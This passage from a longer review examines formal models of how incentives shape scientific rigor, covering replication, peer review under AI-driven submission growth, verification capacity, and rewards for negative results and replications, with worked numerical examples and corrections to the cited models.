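Stewart and Plotkin agree with Smaldino and McElreath that replication alone does not rescue rigor, but find that it can when effort also finds better hypotheses. In one pair of simulations, effort collapsed without replication and rose when labs spent 10% of their studies on it. The settings for this pair are unclear. According to the caption, they match those of the earlier simulation except for *θ*, but the technical minimum it gives is 0.04, the same as in the earlier simulation, where rigor survived without any replication. Stewart and Plotkin's threshold suggests that the real figure was above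 0.08. This error does not affect their mathematical result that a fixed rate of replication enlarges the basin of rigor.

Replication could also keep labs from benefiting from large cuts in effort, which hypothesis choice alone does not prevent. In the careful population at an effort of 7, suppose the literature holds five studies per lab. By the payoff formula, a lab that drops to the minimum effort no longer benefits once about 10% of studies are replications, because nearly all of its findings would fail when careful labs tried to replicate them. With 50 studies per lab, no rate of replication is enough.

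The formula overstates this protection because it treats a 1% chance of losing 100 points as a sure loss of 1 point. At a 10% rate, fewer than one paper in a hundred gets checked while its lab is still active. Real careless labs would mostly escape with clean records, as the best of them did in the 2016 model. Stewart and Plotkin's simulations include this kind of luck, and replication still helped there, though with small changes in effort rather than large jumps.

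In the model, replication cannot restore rigor to a field that has already lost it. Labs replicate a study with the same methods they use for their own work, so when everyone calls every hypothesis true, every replication succeeds and nobody is penalized. The same happens when Stewart and Plotkin have an outside agency do the replications, because its tests are no stricter than the field's. An agency with its own high standards might do better, but they did not model one.

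In the mathematical analysis, replication dies out when labs can choose how much to replicate. In the worked example, a new study by a lab at an effort of 7 has a 25% chance of producing a finding, so it earns 0.25 points on average, compared with 0.2 for a replication. In the simulations, however, replication settled at around 10% if labs could choose their hypotheses through effort, and stayed very low if they could not. Stewart and Plotkin do not fully explain the difference between the analysis and the simulations. The analysis assumes an infinite population of identical labs, whereas the simulated labs vary.

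Too much replication can destroy rigor. Journals in the model publish every replication whatever it finds, so a lab that mostly replicates gains nothing by being careful and loses time, and effort falls. As labs become more lax, their new studies come out positive more often and earn more points than replications, so they go back to testing new hypotheses, now carelessly. Stewart and Plotkin's diagrams show populations that start with high effort and a lot of replication ending up with neither. Increasing the reward for replications could make this worse. If a replication earned 0.3 points instead of 0.2, it would earn more than a careful lab's new study, and labs would start to shift away from new work.

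Stewart and Plotkin draw four recommendations from all this:

1. Develop theory that lets labs tell strong hypotheses from weak ones, at a cost in effort.
2. Don't rely on replication alone.
3. Fit the remedy to the field, because better methods can make up for weaker theory, and replication can make up for some of either.
4. Remember that "bad science is always a danger", since low-effort publication is probably stable in every field.

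The first recommendation is stricter than a general call for more theory. A theoretical model whose output merely repeats its assumptions does not help anyone tell strong hypotheses from weak ones, and they call building it wasted effort. The recommendation is also in tension with the usual aim of sharing knowledge. A theory that spreads quickly through a field raises everybody's base rate, which improves the field's findings but shrinks the advantage that kept each lab working hard.

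### When good ideas and strict tests come apart

The argument assumes that a single trait controls both how well a lab chooses its hypotheses and how strictly it tests them. Critics would probably challenge this assumption first.

Suppose instead that a lab puts an effort of 7 into choosing its hypotheses and can set its testing effort separately. If it lowers its testing effort from 7 to 6, its output rises by about 0.4%, even before counting any time saved. If it lowers it to 1, its output roughly quadruples. Every step toward laxer testing now raises output, so the local peak disappears. Once the tests reject nothing, good hypotheses no longer bring an advantage, and selection also removes the effort spent finding them.

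Effort spent choosing hypotheses and effort spent testing them may go together in practice. A researcher who spends a year deriving a prediction knows precisely what would contradict it, and may also tend to check the data. But the two are different skills, and a lab with a plausible, well-grounded hypothesis may feel especially entitled to keep adjusting an analysis until the expected effect appears. Stewart and Plotkin's result holds only if a lab cannot cut its testing without also choosing worse hypotheses.

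Stewart and Plotkin assume that labs use theory before they test anything. *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025) considers what can happen when researchers see the results first. In one illustration, half of all theories are good and single out the two best ideas, while bad theories treat every idea as equally promising. If researchers commit themselves in advance, most published ideas come from good theories. If they first look for the strongest result that their theory allows, most come from bad ones, because a theory that permits everything gives them more results to pick from. The parameters were chosen to make the effect large, so the illustration is little evidence of how common it is, but it does show that theory can help careless labs when nobody can tell whether the hypothesis came before the data.

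Editors' preference for surprising results could also cancel the advantage. Every new finding in Stewart and Plotkin's model earns the same reward, but Smaldino points out that surprising results are the easiest to publish and the least likely to be true. A lab that uses theory to find plausible hypotheses will produce fewer surprises. In the worked example, it would lose its whole lead over a lab at an effort of 2 if its findings earned on average 11% less reward than that lab's.

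Copying may also weaken the supply of good theories. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) simulates scientists who build statistical theories and learn from one another. In these simulations, selection for current success reduces the diversity of theories and harms exploration in the long run. Stewart and Plotkin hold the best achievable base rate fixed, so their labs can all copy the same successful colleague without running out of good ideas. The size of the effect in the 2026 model depends heavily on the problem the scientists face and on how well they can theorize, and each scientist can hold only one theory at a time.

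The other side has not rejected the mechanism. Smaldino says his own models leave out theory building. He, Wu and their colleagues accept that investment in theory can turn bad science into good under a wide range of conditions, and they list it among several interventions that may be worth exploring empirically. A useful first test would be whether labs with better-grounded hypotheses also test them more strictly, and whether labs that relax their standards for hypotheses tend to relax their standards for testing too.

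## The case that the outcome depends on how much gets checked

In both the 2016 model and Stewart and Plotkin's, journals publish every new positive result. Neither model includes reviewers who check suspicious papers more closely, or who check less carefully when they have many papers to review. Three models from 2026 let the amount of checking vary. In these models, making research easier can help or harm science, depending on how much papers are checked before they are rewarded. Easier ways of producing papers can also use up the reviewers' time that checking requires.

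*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a synthesis of 230 publications and institutional records, describes a possible sequence of events. As papers become easier to produce, reviewers come under pressure, reviewing becomes more automated, and authors learn to exploit its predictable patterns. Institutions add safeguards, which authors may then learn to evade. Liu and colleagues model part of this sequence mathematically, with authors responding to reviewers and reviewers responding to their workload.

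### Two kinds of author and two kinds of reviewer

Acceptance-oriented authors choose and present their projects to get the best result they can expect in review, while exploratory authors pursue a contribution that reviewers may fail to recognize. Reviewers either check a paper's important claims or rely on proxy review, judging the paper by signs such as a familiar structure, polished presentation or a good automated score. Humans and AI systems can follow any of these strategies.

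The model represents rigor mainly through the reviewers and the scientific value the modelers assign to each kind of paper. "Exploratory" does not mean rigorous, since either kind of author can produce sound or unsound work.

Let *x* be the share of authors who are acceptance-oriented and *y* the share of reviews that are proxy reviews. An author gains a benefit *B* from each acceptance and pays a cost for each submission. The payoff of acceptance-oriented work minus the payoff of exploratory work is

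*g*₀ + *g*₁*y*

Here *g*₀ is the difference when every review is careful. It equals the cost that acceptance-oriented authors save plus *B* times their lead in acceptance rates, which is negative if careful reviewers prefer exploratory work. The formula's second term measures how much better acceptance-oriented work does as proxy review spreads.

For reviewers, the payoff of proxy review minus the payoff of careful review is

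*h*₀ + *h*₁*x*

Proxy review saves time on every paper, while careful review gives reviewers the satisfaction or credit of being accurate. If acceptance-oriented authors submit more papers, or papers that take longer to check, *h*₁ is positive and proxy review becomes more tempting as these authors become more common.

The strategy that pays better then spreads:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*g*₀ + *g*₁*y*)

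d*y*/d*t* = *ky*(1 − *y*)(*h*₀ + *h*₁*x*)

where *k* sets how fast reviewers adjust compared with authors. Change is slow when nearly everyone does the same thing, because there are few people left to convert or few to imitate.

These equations can describe either selection on output, with authors copying more successful colleagues, or deliberate switching. Copying is a less convincing explanation of reviewers' behavior because few people owe their careers to reviewing quickly, although fast reviewers can spend the time they save on their own papers.

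The system is bistable if *g*₁ and *h*₁ are positive and both payoff differences change sign:

*g*₀ < 0 < *g*₀ + *g*₁ and *h*₀ < 0 < *h*₀ + *h*₁

For two outcomes to be stable, authors must gain more from exploratory work when all reviews are careful, and more from acceptance-oriented work when all are proxy reviews. Reviewers must prefer careful review when all authors do exploratory work, and proxy review when none do. One stable outcome then combines exploratory work with careful review, and the other combines acceptance-oriented work with proxy review.

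### A worked example

Liu and colleagues illustrate the model with made-up numbers, setting the value of acceptance to an author at 1.

| | Acceptance-oriented | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a submission | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Accepted by careful reviewers | 45% | 65% |
| Accepted by proxy reviewers | 65% | 45% |
| Author's net payoff if all reviews are careful | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Author's net payoff if all are proxy reviews | 0.55 | 0.25 |
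| Scientific value of an accepted paper | 0.6 | 1 |

For authors, the payoff from acceptance-oriented work minus the payoff from the alternative is −0.1 + 0.4*y*, where *y* is the share of reviews that are proxy reviews. Acceptance-oriented work therefore has the higher payoff once *y* exceeds 25%. For reviewers, the payoff from proxy review minus the payoff from careful review is −0.2 + 0.4*x*, where *x* is the share of authors who are acceptance-oriented, so they prefer proxy review once *x* exceeds 50%. Because acceptance-oriented papers take less effort to produce, authors start to switch while most reviews are still careful.

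A field below both thresholds moves toward careful review, and a field above both moves toward proxy review. If a field has crossed only one threshold, the result depends on whether authors or reviewers adjust first. Suppose 40% of authors are acceptance-oriented and 40% of reviews are proxy reviews, so reviewers are becoming more careful while authors are becoming less exploratory. In the model, this field ends up with proxy review if *k* is 1, but with careful review if reviewers adjust four times as fast. Faster adjustment by reviewers has the opposite effect in a field with 60% acceptance-oriented authors and 12% proxy reviews. That field ends up with careful review if *k* is 1 but with proxy review if *k* is 4, because reviewers give up on careful work before authors have time to change.

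Both stable outcomes have the same acceptance rate, 65%, so a count of publications would show no difference between them. But the accepted scientific value per submission is 0.65 with careful review and 0.39 with proxy review, which is 40% lower.

That loss comes entirely from the last row of the table. If an accepted acceptance-oriented paper were worth 1.2 instead of 0.6, authors and reviewers would behave as before, and the proxy outcome would produce 0.78. The model explains how a field can get stuck with proxy review, but judging whether that is bad requires an independent measure of scientific value.

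In one respect, this model protects careful work better than Stewart and Plotkin's does. In their model, a lab that jumped straight to the minimum effort could publish almost five times as much as its careful neighbors. In this one, a lone acceptance-oriented author among careful reviewers earns 0.35 while everyone else earns 0.45, however abruptly that author changed methods. This protection holds only while careful reviewers can tell the two kinds of work apart and acceptance-oriented authors don't submit many more papers than careful authors do.

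### Audits, rewards and temporary support

Suppose all the ordinary reviewers in a field use proxies, and an institution pays outside experts to audit some submissions, checking them carefully and deciding whether to accept them. Authors prefer exploratory work when less than 25% of the reviewing they face is proxy review, so the audits must cover more than 75% of submissions to make authors switch. If the audits cover only half, authors prefer exploratory work when less than 50% of ordinary reviews use proxies, compared with 25% without audits. That can save a field where proxy review is not yet widespread, but universal proxy review remains stable.

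An audit rate above 75% comes close to replacing the review system. The calculation also assumes that the auditors come from outside the pool of volunteer reviewers. If the institution recruited auditors from that already overworked pool, the remaining reviewers would have more reason to cut corners.

Institutions could instead reward careful reviewing. In the example, a reward above 0.2 is enough, because proxy review never benefits a reviewer by more than that. Reviewers' and authors' payoffs are on separate scales in the model, so 0.2 does not mean a fifth of the reward for a publication.

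The reward need not be permanent. Liu and colleagues model a field where 80% of authors start out acceptance-oriented and 80% of reviews rely on proxies, then offer a reward of 0.3 for a limited time. The field reverts if the reward ends after 42 units of model time, but by 43 enough people have changed their behavior for careful review and exploratory work to keep spreading without it. Model time has no equivalent in months or years, so the result suggests ending support based on how far practices have changed rather than on a fixed date.

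### When authors double their output

The careful outcome is much more fragile if acceptance-oriented authors can write papers faster. Suppose they submit two papers in the time an exploratory author submits one. Even if every reviewer is careful, acceptance-oriented authors then earn 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, compared with 0.45 for exploratory authors. The careful outcome is no longer stable, and both starting points that Liu and colleagues test end in proxy review. By the same arithmetic, an increase in output of about 29% would be enough to make the careful outcome unstable.

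Audits cannot solve this problem, because acceptance-oriented work would bring greater rewards even if auditors checked every submission. Careful reviewers would have to accept less than 32.5% of acceptance-oriented papers, down from 45%. The quality of checking therefore matters as well as the amount.

The total value of published work also need not fall when careful review collapses. With doubled output, the proxy outcome yields 0.78 units of value per researcher, compared with 0.65 for the careful outcome. On these numbers, total value falls if output rises by between 29% and 67% and grows if output rises by more, although each paper is worth less. These totals leave out the time reviewers and readers spend on the extra papers. Liu and colleagues also kept reviewers' incentives fixed in this test, although twice as many submissions would presumably add to reviewers' workload.

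Limited space in journals and conferences creates another problem. In Liu and colleagues' model, a cap on acceptances cuts everyone's chances in proportion. A field that starts near the careful outcome then ends up with careful review but about 25% acceptance-oriented authors. The cap reduces the rewards of acceptance but not the effort of writing a paper, so papers that take less effort gain an advantage. Real editors rank papers instead of rejecting them at random, which might weaken this effect.

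### When the feedback is weaker

The trap depends on authors and reviewers reinforcing each other's habits. If acceptance-oriented papers create no extra work for reviewers, both tested starting points lead to careful review. That could happen if the number of reviewers grew with submissions, or if software made claims easier to check. If reviewers value careful checking much more when acceptance-oriented work is common, the field cycles without settling into either outcome. Proxy review encourages acceptance-oriented work, reviewers respond by checking more, authors return to exploratory work, and reviewers check less again.

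A feedback loop can also make a problem worse without creating a second stable outcome. *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) models researchers deciding whether to send a finished paper to an elite journal. When more of them submit, the journal must overwork its best reviewers or use less accurate ones. Review becomes more random, which encourages researchers with weaker papers to submit, and submissions rise again. Under reasonable settings, Bergstrom and Gross think this loop is more likely to magnify the effect of an outside change, such as a bigger career reward for publishing in top journals, than to continue until everyone submits everything. A field like this would get worse gradually, and would recover gradually if the pressure eased.

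### Honest work when checking is scarce

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, treat the capacity to check as a fixed resource. They define verification pressure as

*Λ* = *RC* / *K*

where *R* is the number of claims that arrive in a given period, *C* is the cost of getting decisive evidence about one claim, and *K* is the community's capacity for such work. A noisy experiment can have a high *C* even if each run is cheap, because no single run settles the question. The chance that reviewers check a claim, *q*, is 1 if *Λ* is at most 1, and 1/*Λ* otherwise. If a field can check half of its claims and the number of claims doubles, it can check only a quarter.

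Reviewers score unchecked papers by proxies, which add random error. You and colleagues calculate the correlation between a paper's score and its true value as

1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)²*n*)

where *n* is the variance of the proxy error divided by the variance of true value across papers. With an *n* of 5, the correlation is 0.67 when reviewers check half the papers and 0.51 when they check a quarter. Mature fields are especially exposed, because as real improvements shrink, papers differ less in true value and *n* rises.

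The formula does not quite match the process they describe. It gives every paper a blend of a checked and an unchecked score, but they assume that reviewers check some papers and not others. Under that assumption, (1 − *q*) should not be squared, and the two correlations fall to 0.53 and 0.46. The result has the same direction, but partial checking protects scores less than reported.

Their main theorem concerns authors. A researcher puts a share *t* of working time into making claims that would survive a check, and the rest into making the paper look good by cheap measures. The payoff is

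*f*(*t*) + (1 − *q*)*m*(1 − *t*)

where *f* is the return on truth-directed work, which rises with *t* but ever more slowly, and *m* is the return on appearances when nobody checks. The researcher adds truth-directed work until its marginal return falls to (1 − *q*)*m*. So as checking becomes scarcer, or as AI makes it easier to look good, *t* falls. If (1 − *q*)*m* is at least as large as the return on the very first bit of truth-directed work, the best choice is to do none.

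For example, suppose *f*(*t*) = 2*t* − *t*². If *m* is 1, a researcher spends 75% of the time on truth-directed work when reviewers check half of all papers, and 50% when they check none. If *m* is 3, the share is 25% when reviewers check half of all papers, and zero when they check a third.

Honest work therefore collapses only if checking is scarce and the return on appearances is high enough. You et al. call the collapse "a mathematical inevitability" if checking capacity stays fixed while claims and the ease of imitation grow exponentially. That conclusion assumes that AI keeps raising the return on appearances but not on honest work, and a tool that speeds up real experiments could raise both.

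The theorem's condition for collapse does not include *n*, so a prestigious journal's scores may still track the truth well after its authors have lost their reason to do careful work. You et al. conclude that a good reputation reflects past pressure on reviewers and offers little protection against future pressure.

They recommend using AI to check claims instead of imitating reviewers' scores. An AI system could link each claim to its evidence, rerun code, or repeat an experiment with different random seeds. A system that only predicts scores makes it easier to optimize papers for those scores without adding any capacity to check claims. They also propose random audits after acceptance and argue that even a low audit rate would deter fragile work, because authors whose results fail have something to lose. But their model includes no such penalty, and in it a small increase in checking only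 slightly reduces the return on appearances. In the 2016 model, harsh but rare penalties did not preserve rigor.

### Editors who cannot see quality

Neither of these models explains where reviewers' time comes from. In *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), reviewers are volunteers who give more hours when they expect each hour to establish more scientific value. Researchers know the quality of their own work and choose the scope of each project, which an editor can see. The editor decides in advance how deeply reviewers will examine projects of each scope.

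Scope helps the editor tell stronger work from weaker work because ambitious projects are harder for weaker researchers to produce. Suppose a weaker researcher would gain 2 points from getting the treatment meant for stronger work, and writing each extra page takes effort worth 0.1 points. Requiring 20 extra pages would deter imitation. If AI reduces the effort to 0.01 points per page, the editor has to require 200 extra pages, which reviewers then have to examine. Achim proves that as the effort per page keeps falling, maintaining a fixed difference in treatment eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget provides.

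The editor can instead treat strong and weak work more alike, giving strong work less scrutiny than it deserves and weak work more. This discourages imitation but wastes reviewers' time on less valuable papers. Past some level of technology, reviewers therefore establish no more knowledge in a given number of hours than before, and possibly less, even if the editor chooses as well as possible. Reviewers notice that their work achieves less and volunteer fewer hours, which adds to the loss. If 10% more reviewer time would produce about 5% more verified knowledge, and the burden of reviewing grows with the square of the hours, this reduction in hours turns a 3% loss into about 4%.

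The decline may stop if the editor eventually treats all papers alike, because making papers easier to write then has no further effect. Achim also identifies a case in which the decline continues, where stronger researchers have an advantage in projects with broad scope and lighter review.

Cheaper research can also help in this model:

- If editors can observe quality directly, verified knowledge and reviewer time never fall as research gets cheaper, and may rise.
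- If researchers pay for the reviewer time they use, cheaper research raises the total benefit to society after subtracting the costs of research and review.
- At lower levels of technology, cheaper research can make worthwhile projects possible before imitation becomes the main problem.

Even past the threshold, society may be better off if the savings on research outweigh the lost knowledge. Better checking tools and better early information about quality help at any level of technology. Submission fees that rise with a project's scope can too, because AI does not lower the fee. A flat fee doesn't separate strong work from weak in the same way, since everyone who submits pays the same amount.

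Unlike the other models, Achim's does not reward publication counts, so it does not show careless methods spreading through selection on output. Researchers gain only from the value that review establishes, and they all benefit from deeper review. Checking can still deteriorate in the model if editors cannot tell in advance which papers deserve attention.

### What each model assumes about reviewers

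| | Liu and colleagues | You and colleagues | Achim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers choose | Whether to check carefully | Nothing; capacity limits how many claims they check | How many hours to volunteer |
| What motivates them | Saving time, or being accurate | Not modeled | The expected scientific value of an hour's work |
| What authors change | The kind of research they do | How much work goes into truth or appearances | The scope of their projects |
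| Effect of cheaper papers | Can tip a field into proxy review | Less truth-directed work, possibly none | Past a threshold, verified knowledge stops rising and may fall |

When overloaded, reviewers in the first model keep reviewing but stop checking, while those in Achim's leave. The first model is built around two stable outcomes, so it gives the strongest reason to expect that a temporary reform could have permanent effects. Achim's model can also have more than one equilibrium, but Achim analyzes only the one with the most reviewer time and does not study temporary reforms. The model by You and colleagues has what they call a "phase transition", but each level of checking leads to one best choice for authors, whatever the field's history. The gains from more checking would therefore disappear if checking capacity fell back.

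Achim cites publishers' figures that show growing pressure but not which response is more common. Submissions to Elsevier journals rose by about 20% in 2025, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%. On one major submission system, invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, so the total number of accepted invitations may have changed little. Reviewers may simply be getting more requests than they can handle, and the figures don't measure how carefully they read.

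### What data would estimate the models

None of the three models uses settings measured in a real field. To estimate the first model's settings, researchers would need to compare how acceptance-oriented and exploratory papers fare under careful review and under proxy review. Giving reviewers a more polished version of the same paper would show how much they respond to presentation, but not how they treat a different kind of research.

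They would also need to know how workload affects checking. The machine-learning conference ICLR recorded 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers in 2026, or about four each, but that average doesn't show how a fifth paper would affect the care reviewers take with the other four. A conference could assign different workloads at random and record which claims reviewers actually check. Asking reviewers whether they used AI would not be enough, because they can use a language model either to check a claim or to avoid checking it.

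For the second model, You et al. suggest counting claims instead of papers, logging how long it takes to verify them, and recording how often a rerun changes a decision. Audits could also be used to estimate *n*. The spread of the audited results approximates how much papers differ in true value, while the gap between reported and audited results shows how much error the proxies miss. If a field's scores kept tracking the truth closely despite high pressure and noisy proxies, the model would be wrong or incomplete.

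Testing Achim's model requires different evidence, on how much AI makes broad projects easier for stronger and weaker researchers, whether scope still predicts which claims survive checking, and whether reviewers give more time when they expect better papers. Existing evidence bears on these questions only indirectly. A 2025 study that Achim cites found that more sophisticated writing was associated with lower publication success among manuscripts written with AI help, the reverse of the pattern among other manuscripts. That suggests one visible sign of quality has lost its value, but the study measured writing style and publication rather than scope and verification.

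## Whether rewarding negative results and replications favors careful work

In the 2016 model, a lab that carefully tests a false hypothesis usually gets no credit, because journals don't publish negative results. Journals and employers could reward such work by giving credit for negative results or more credit for replications. But in some models these reforms make research worse, depending on what a lab has to do to get the credit.

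### Cleaner journals without better labs

*Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) extends the 2016 model to test what journals and funders could achieve while hiring committees keep counting papers. As before, there are 100 labs, one hypothesis in ten is true, and statistical power is 0.8. Each lab's false-positive rate starts at 0.05 and now evolves directly. Journals publish a negative result with probability *p*, which can also represent that result's prestige relative to a positive one. Reviewers block false positives and false negatives with probability *r*. Each lab starts with enough money for ten studies and then has to win grants.

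When *p* and *r* were both zero, false-positive rates rose sharply, whether grants went to the labs with the most publications or to labs picked at random. Publishing negative results helped only if journals treated them almost the same as positive ones, and better reviewing helped only if it was nearly perfect. When combined, the two reforms worked at lower levels, but those levels still had to be high.

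The model's rules explain why. When a lab tests a false hypothesis, a positive result earns a paper with probability 1 − *r*, and a negative result earns one with probability *p*. A laxer lab gets more of the first and fewer of the second, so laxity pays as long as 1 − *r* is greater than *p*. If grants ignore rigor, careful labs publish more only when

*p* + *r* > 1

This threshold follows from Smaldino and colleagues' assumptions, although they do not state it. If reviewers catch 30% of errors, for example, a negative result must be worth more than 70% as much as a positive one. Current practice probably falls well short of that. For *The state of null results*, Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers in 2024. Only 30% of those who had obtained null results had ever submitted any to a journal, although 98% of all respondents saw value in sharing them.

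Below the threshold, reviewers can still reduce the share of published findings that are false. Suppose labs have become so lax that every false hypothesis tests positive. With no effective review, 92% of published findings are false. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, the figure falls to 53%, even though the labs are no more careful. Publishing these labs' negative results would not help readers, because the labs get negative results only by mistake, when the hypothesis is true.

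The way Smaldino and colleagues measure false discoveries also makes publishing negative results look more helpful than it is. They divide all wrong results, including false negatives, by all published results, so publishing a correct negative result lowers the figure. If labs kept their initial false-positive rate of 0.05 and journals published every result, this measure would drop from 36% to 6.5%. But 36% of the positive findings would still be false, so they would be no more reliable for a doctor looking up a promising treatment.

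If journals' new policies improve the published literature but labs remain careless, the improvement is also fragile. Smaldino and colleagues warn that the field could quickly go back to publishing poor work if something disrupted those policies.

Funding that targeted rigor did change those habits. When each grant went to the most rigorous of ten applicants, false-positive rates stayed low as long as grants were small. A simulated lab lasts about a hundred rounds and each study costs one unit, so a lab with grants of 10 must keep winning them, while a single grant of 85 pays for most of its career. With large grants, early luck mattered more and methods could still become less rigorous, but even small improvements in reviewing or in the publication of negative results helped. Giving about a fifth of grants to the most rigorous labs and the rest at random also helped, as did a lottery that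 excluded labs with false-positive rates above 30%. All this assumes that funders can see how rigorous a lab is, which Smaldino and colleagues admit is notoriously hard.

Their model also leaves out the time that rigor takes, and they expect that including it would weaken the reforms. The speeds in the 2016 model allow a rough estimate of how much. If journals published every result and reviewers caught no errors, each study would produce one paper. A lab at the minimum effort would complete 100 studies in the time a lab with an effort of 75 completed 62.5, so it would publish 60% more. Even if negative results earned full credit, reviewers would have to catch about 65% of errors for the careful lab to do better. Equal credit for negative results removes the reward for false positives, but labs still compete on speed.

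### Why paying for negative results can shrink studies

Statistical power is fixed in the 2019 model, but it evolves through sample size in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021). Simulated scientists compete to answer the same questions, and others imitate the scientists who succeed. A larger sample gives a study more power but takes longer to collect, so a rival may publish first. Rewarding whoever publishes first led scientists to use smaller samples, and so did large rewards for negative results.

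Tiokhin's *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* explains the second finding, which surprised the modelers. A publication earned the same reward regardless of the study's statistical power. Small studies often miss real effects, but once negative results were well rewarded, a scientist lost little by missing one.

A simpler calculation, which is not part of their model, isolates the mechanism. Suppose that a study takes *k* units of time to set up and one more unit for each of its *n* observations. If positive and negative results pay equally, every study earns 1 point, and a lab's payoff per unit of time is

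1 / (*k* + *n*)

Each extra observation lowers this, so a lab does best by running the smallest study that a journal will accept. The base rate, the power and the false-positive rate no longer appear in the formula, because the lab is rewarded whatever it finds.

Now suppose that a positive result earns 1 point and a negative result earns *v*, which is less than 1. The payoff becomes

[*v* + (1 − *v*)*q*] / (*k* + *n*)

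where *q* is the chance of a positive result, *bW* + (1 − *b*)*α* as before. A larger sample detects more true effects and so raises *q*, which gives the lab some reason to collect more data. The table shows the sample size that pays best when one hypothesis in five is true, the false-positive rate is 0.05, and real effects are half a standard deviation in size. (The test is a one-sided comparison of a single group with a known value, so the samples are smaller than most real studies would need.)

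| Reward for a negative result (*v*) | Best sample size if set-up is cheap (*k* = 20) | Best sample size if set-up is costly (*k* = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 (power 64%) | 41 (power 94%) |
| 0.1 | 3 (power 22%) | 35 (power 91%) |
| 0.5 | 1 (power 13%) | 13 (power 56%) |
| 1 | 1 (power 13%) | 1 (power 13%) |

When studies take few resources to set up, rewarding a negative result a tenth as much as a positive one cuts the optimal sample size from 16 to 3. When set-up takes many resources, the same reward has little effect. Labs must set up each study separately, so high set-up requirements put those that run many small studies at a disadvantage. But these requirements do not keep samples large once negative results earn full credit, because a lab then gets no extra reward for detecting an effect.

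Tiokhin and colleagues also found that making studies harder to start led to larger samples. They suggest that preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, may improve research partly because it makes each study harder to start. By the same reasoning, reforms that make science more efficient, such as faster decisions by journals, could lower its quality.

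Credit for researchers who report a finding second had a better effect than credit for negative results. The journal eLife and the PLOS journals offer "scoop protection", which lets researchers publish a finding even if someone else has just published the same one. In the model, this led to larger samples because scientists who took longer had less to lose. Scoop protection removes a penalty for slow work, whereas flat credit for negative results rewards fast work. But according to Lab Manager's *How to foster innovation in science*, some scientists in the model kept working on questions that others had already answered, so the population investigated fewer questions in total.

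Real data support the part of the argument about racing. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes Hill and Stein's study of projects to determine protein structures. Scientists in the most competitive races deposited their results two months sooner than those working on lower-priority proteins, and their work was of significantly lower quality. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, concludes that the more important projects are done worse. These data don't test the claim about negative results, which rests on models alone.

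### Paying only for well-powered negative results

The obvious fix is to reward a negative result only if the study had a good chance of finding an effect. In the example with short set-up, a study needs 25 observations for 80% power. Suppose negative results earn full credit from studies at least that large and nothing from smaller ones. A lab that collects 25 observations then earns 1/45, or about 0.022 points per unit of time, while a lab that ignores the rule and relies on its positive results earns at most about 0.005, with 16 observations.

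A much smaller reward, anything above about 1% of the value of a positive result, is still enough to move labs from 16 observations to 25, because the two sample sizes yield almost the same return without it. A reward of 0.1 raises the best sample size from 16 to 25 if it comes with a power requirement, but shrinks it to 3 if it has no conditions.

A power requirement still leaves loopholes. Labs will stop at exactly 25 observations, since a 26th takes time and adds too little reward to justify it. Power also depends on the size of the effect a lab says it expects, and a lab that doubles that figure needs only about a quarter as many observations. Reviewers also have to judge whether the measurements would have picked up a real effect, because a faulty instrument or a confusing questionnaire can hide one however many participants there are.

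### How much a negative result tells anyone

Selection aside, it is not obvious that journals should publish every negative result. In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, McElreath and Smaldino (2015) modeled how a field's published record separates true hypotheses from false ones. Researchers in the model either test a new hypothesis or repeat a published one chosen at random. Each hypothesis has a tally, which is its number of published positive results minus published negative ones. Over time, replication raises the tallies of true hypotheses and lowers those of false ones. McElreath and Smaldino used the model to examine how many of the hypotheses with a given tally are true.

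Publishing every result was rarely the best policy. When true hypotheses and replications are both rare, withholding some negative results on new hypotheses makes a given tally more trustworthy, provided the false-positive rate is lower than the chance of missing a true effect. A study with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate meets this condition, because it misses 20% of true effects. Withholding failed replications helps only if the false-positive rate is above one half. McElreath and Smaldino hope rates never get that high, but in their 2016 model the labs' rates did.

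In Colquhoun's example, a failed replication is far more informative than a first negative result. The careful lab runs 1,000 tests, and 875 come out negative. If journals publish every result and researchers choose what to repeat at random, seven out of eight replications go to ideas that have already failed once. Readers also learn little from a first negative result, because it raises the chance that a hypothesis is false only from 90% to 98%. A hypothesis with one positive result has a 64% chance of being true, and if an equally good replication then fails, the chance drops to 27%.

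Much of the case against publishing new negative results assumes that researchers choose at random which findings to replicate. Few would choose to replicate a failed idea, and if they concentrated on positive findings, published failures would not distract them. McElreath and Smaldino suspect that their model overstates the case against publication because it ignores the effort wasted when several teams unknowingly try the same bad idea. They add that publishing all results may be best where false positives are rare or there are few hypotheses to test.

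Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. If a test is more likely to come out positive for a true hypothesis than for a false one, and most positive findings are nevertheless false, then negative results are right more often than positive ones. More than half of positive findings are false when the base rate is below

*α* / (*W* + *α*)

which is about 6% with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and 12.5% with a power of 0.35. For psychology before its recent reforms, Pollanen assumes a base rate of 10% and a power of 0.35. A positive result is then right 44% of the time and a negative result 93% of the time. On these figures, journals that prefer positive results are selecting the less reliable kind.

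The condition is stricter than necessary. With a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, negative results are more reliable than positive ones whenever fewer than about 35% of tested hypotheses are true. So the careful lab's negative results are also more reliable than its positive ones (98% are correct, against 64%), even though most of its positive results are true.

Pollanen calls negative results "more informative" in such fields, but a result can be reliable without being informative. In the psychology example, the hypothesis had a 90% chance of being false before anyone tested it, so a negative result was already likely to be right. The negative result raised that chance only to 93%, while a positive result would have raised the chance that the hypothesis was true from 10% to 44%.

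If 90% of the hypotheses a field tests are false, a lab that ran no experiments and reported "no effect" for every one would be right 90% of the time. An institution that paid for negative results that later proved correct would pay this lab well. The institution has to judge how the study was done, because a correct negative result is little evidence of careful work.

### Registered reports

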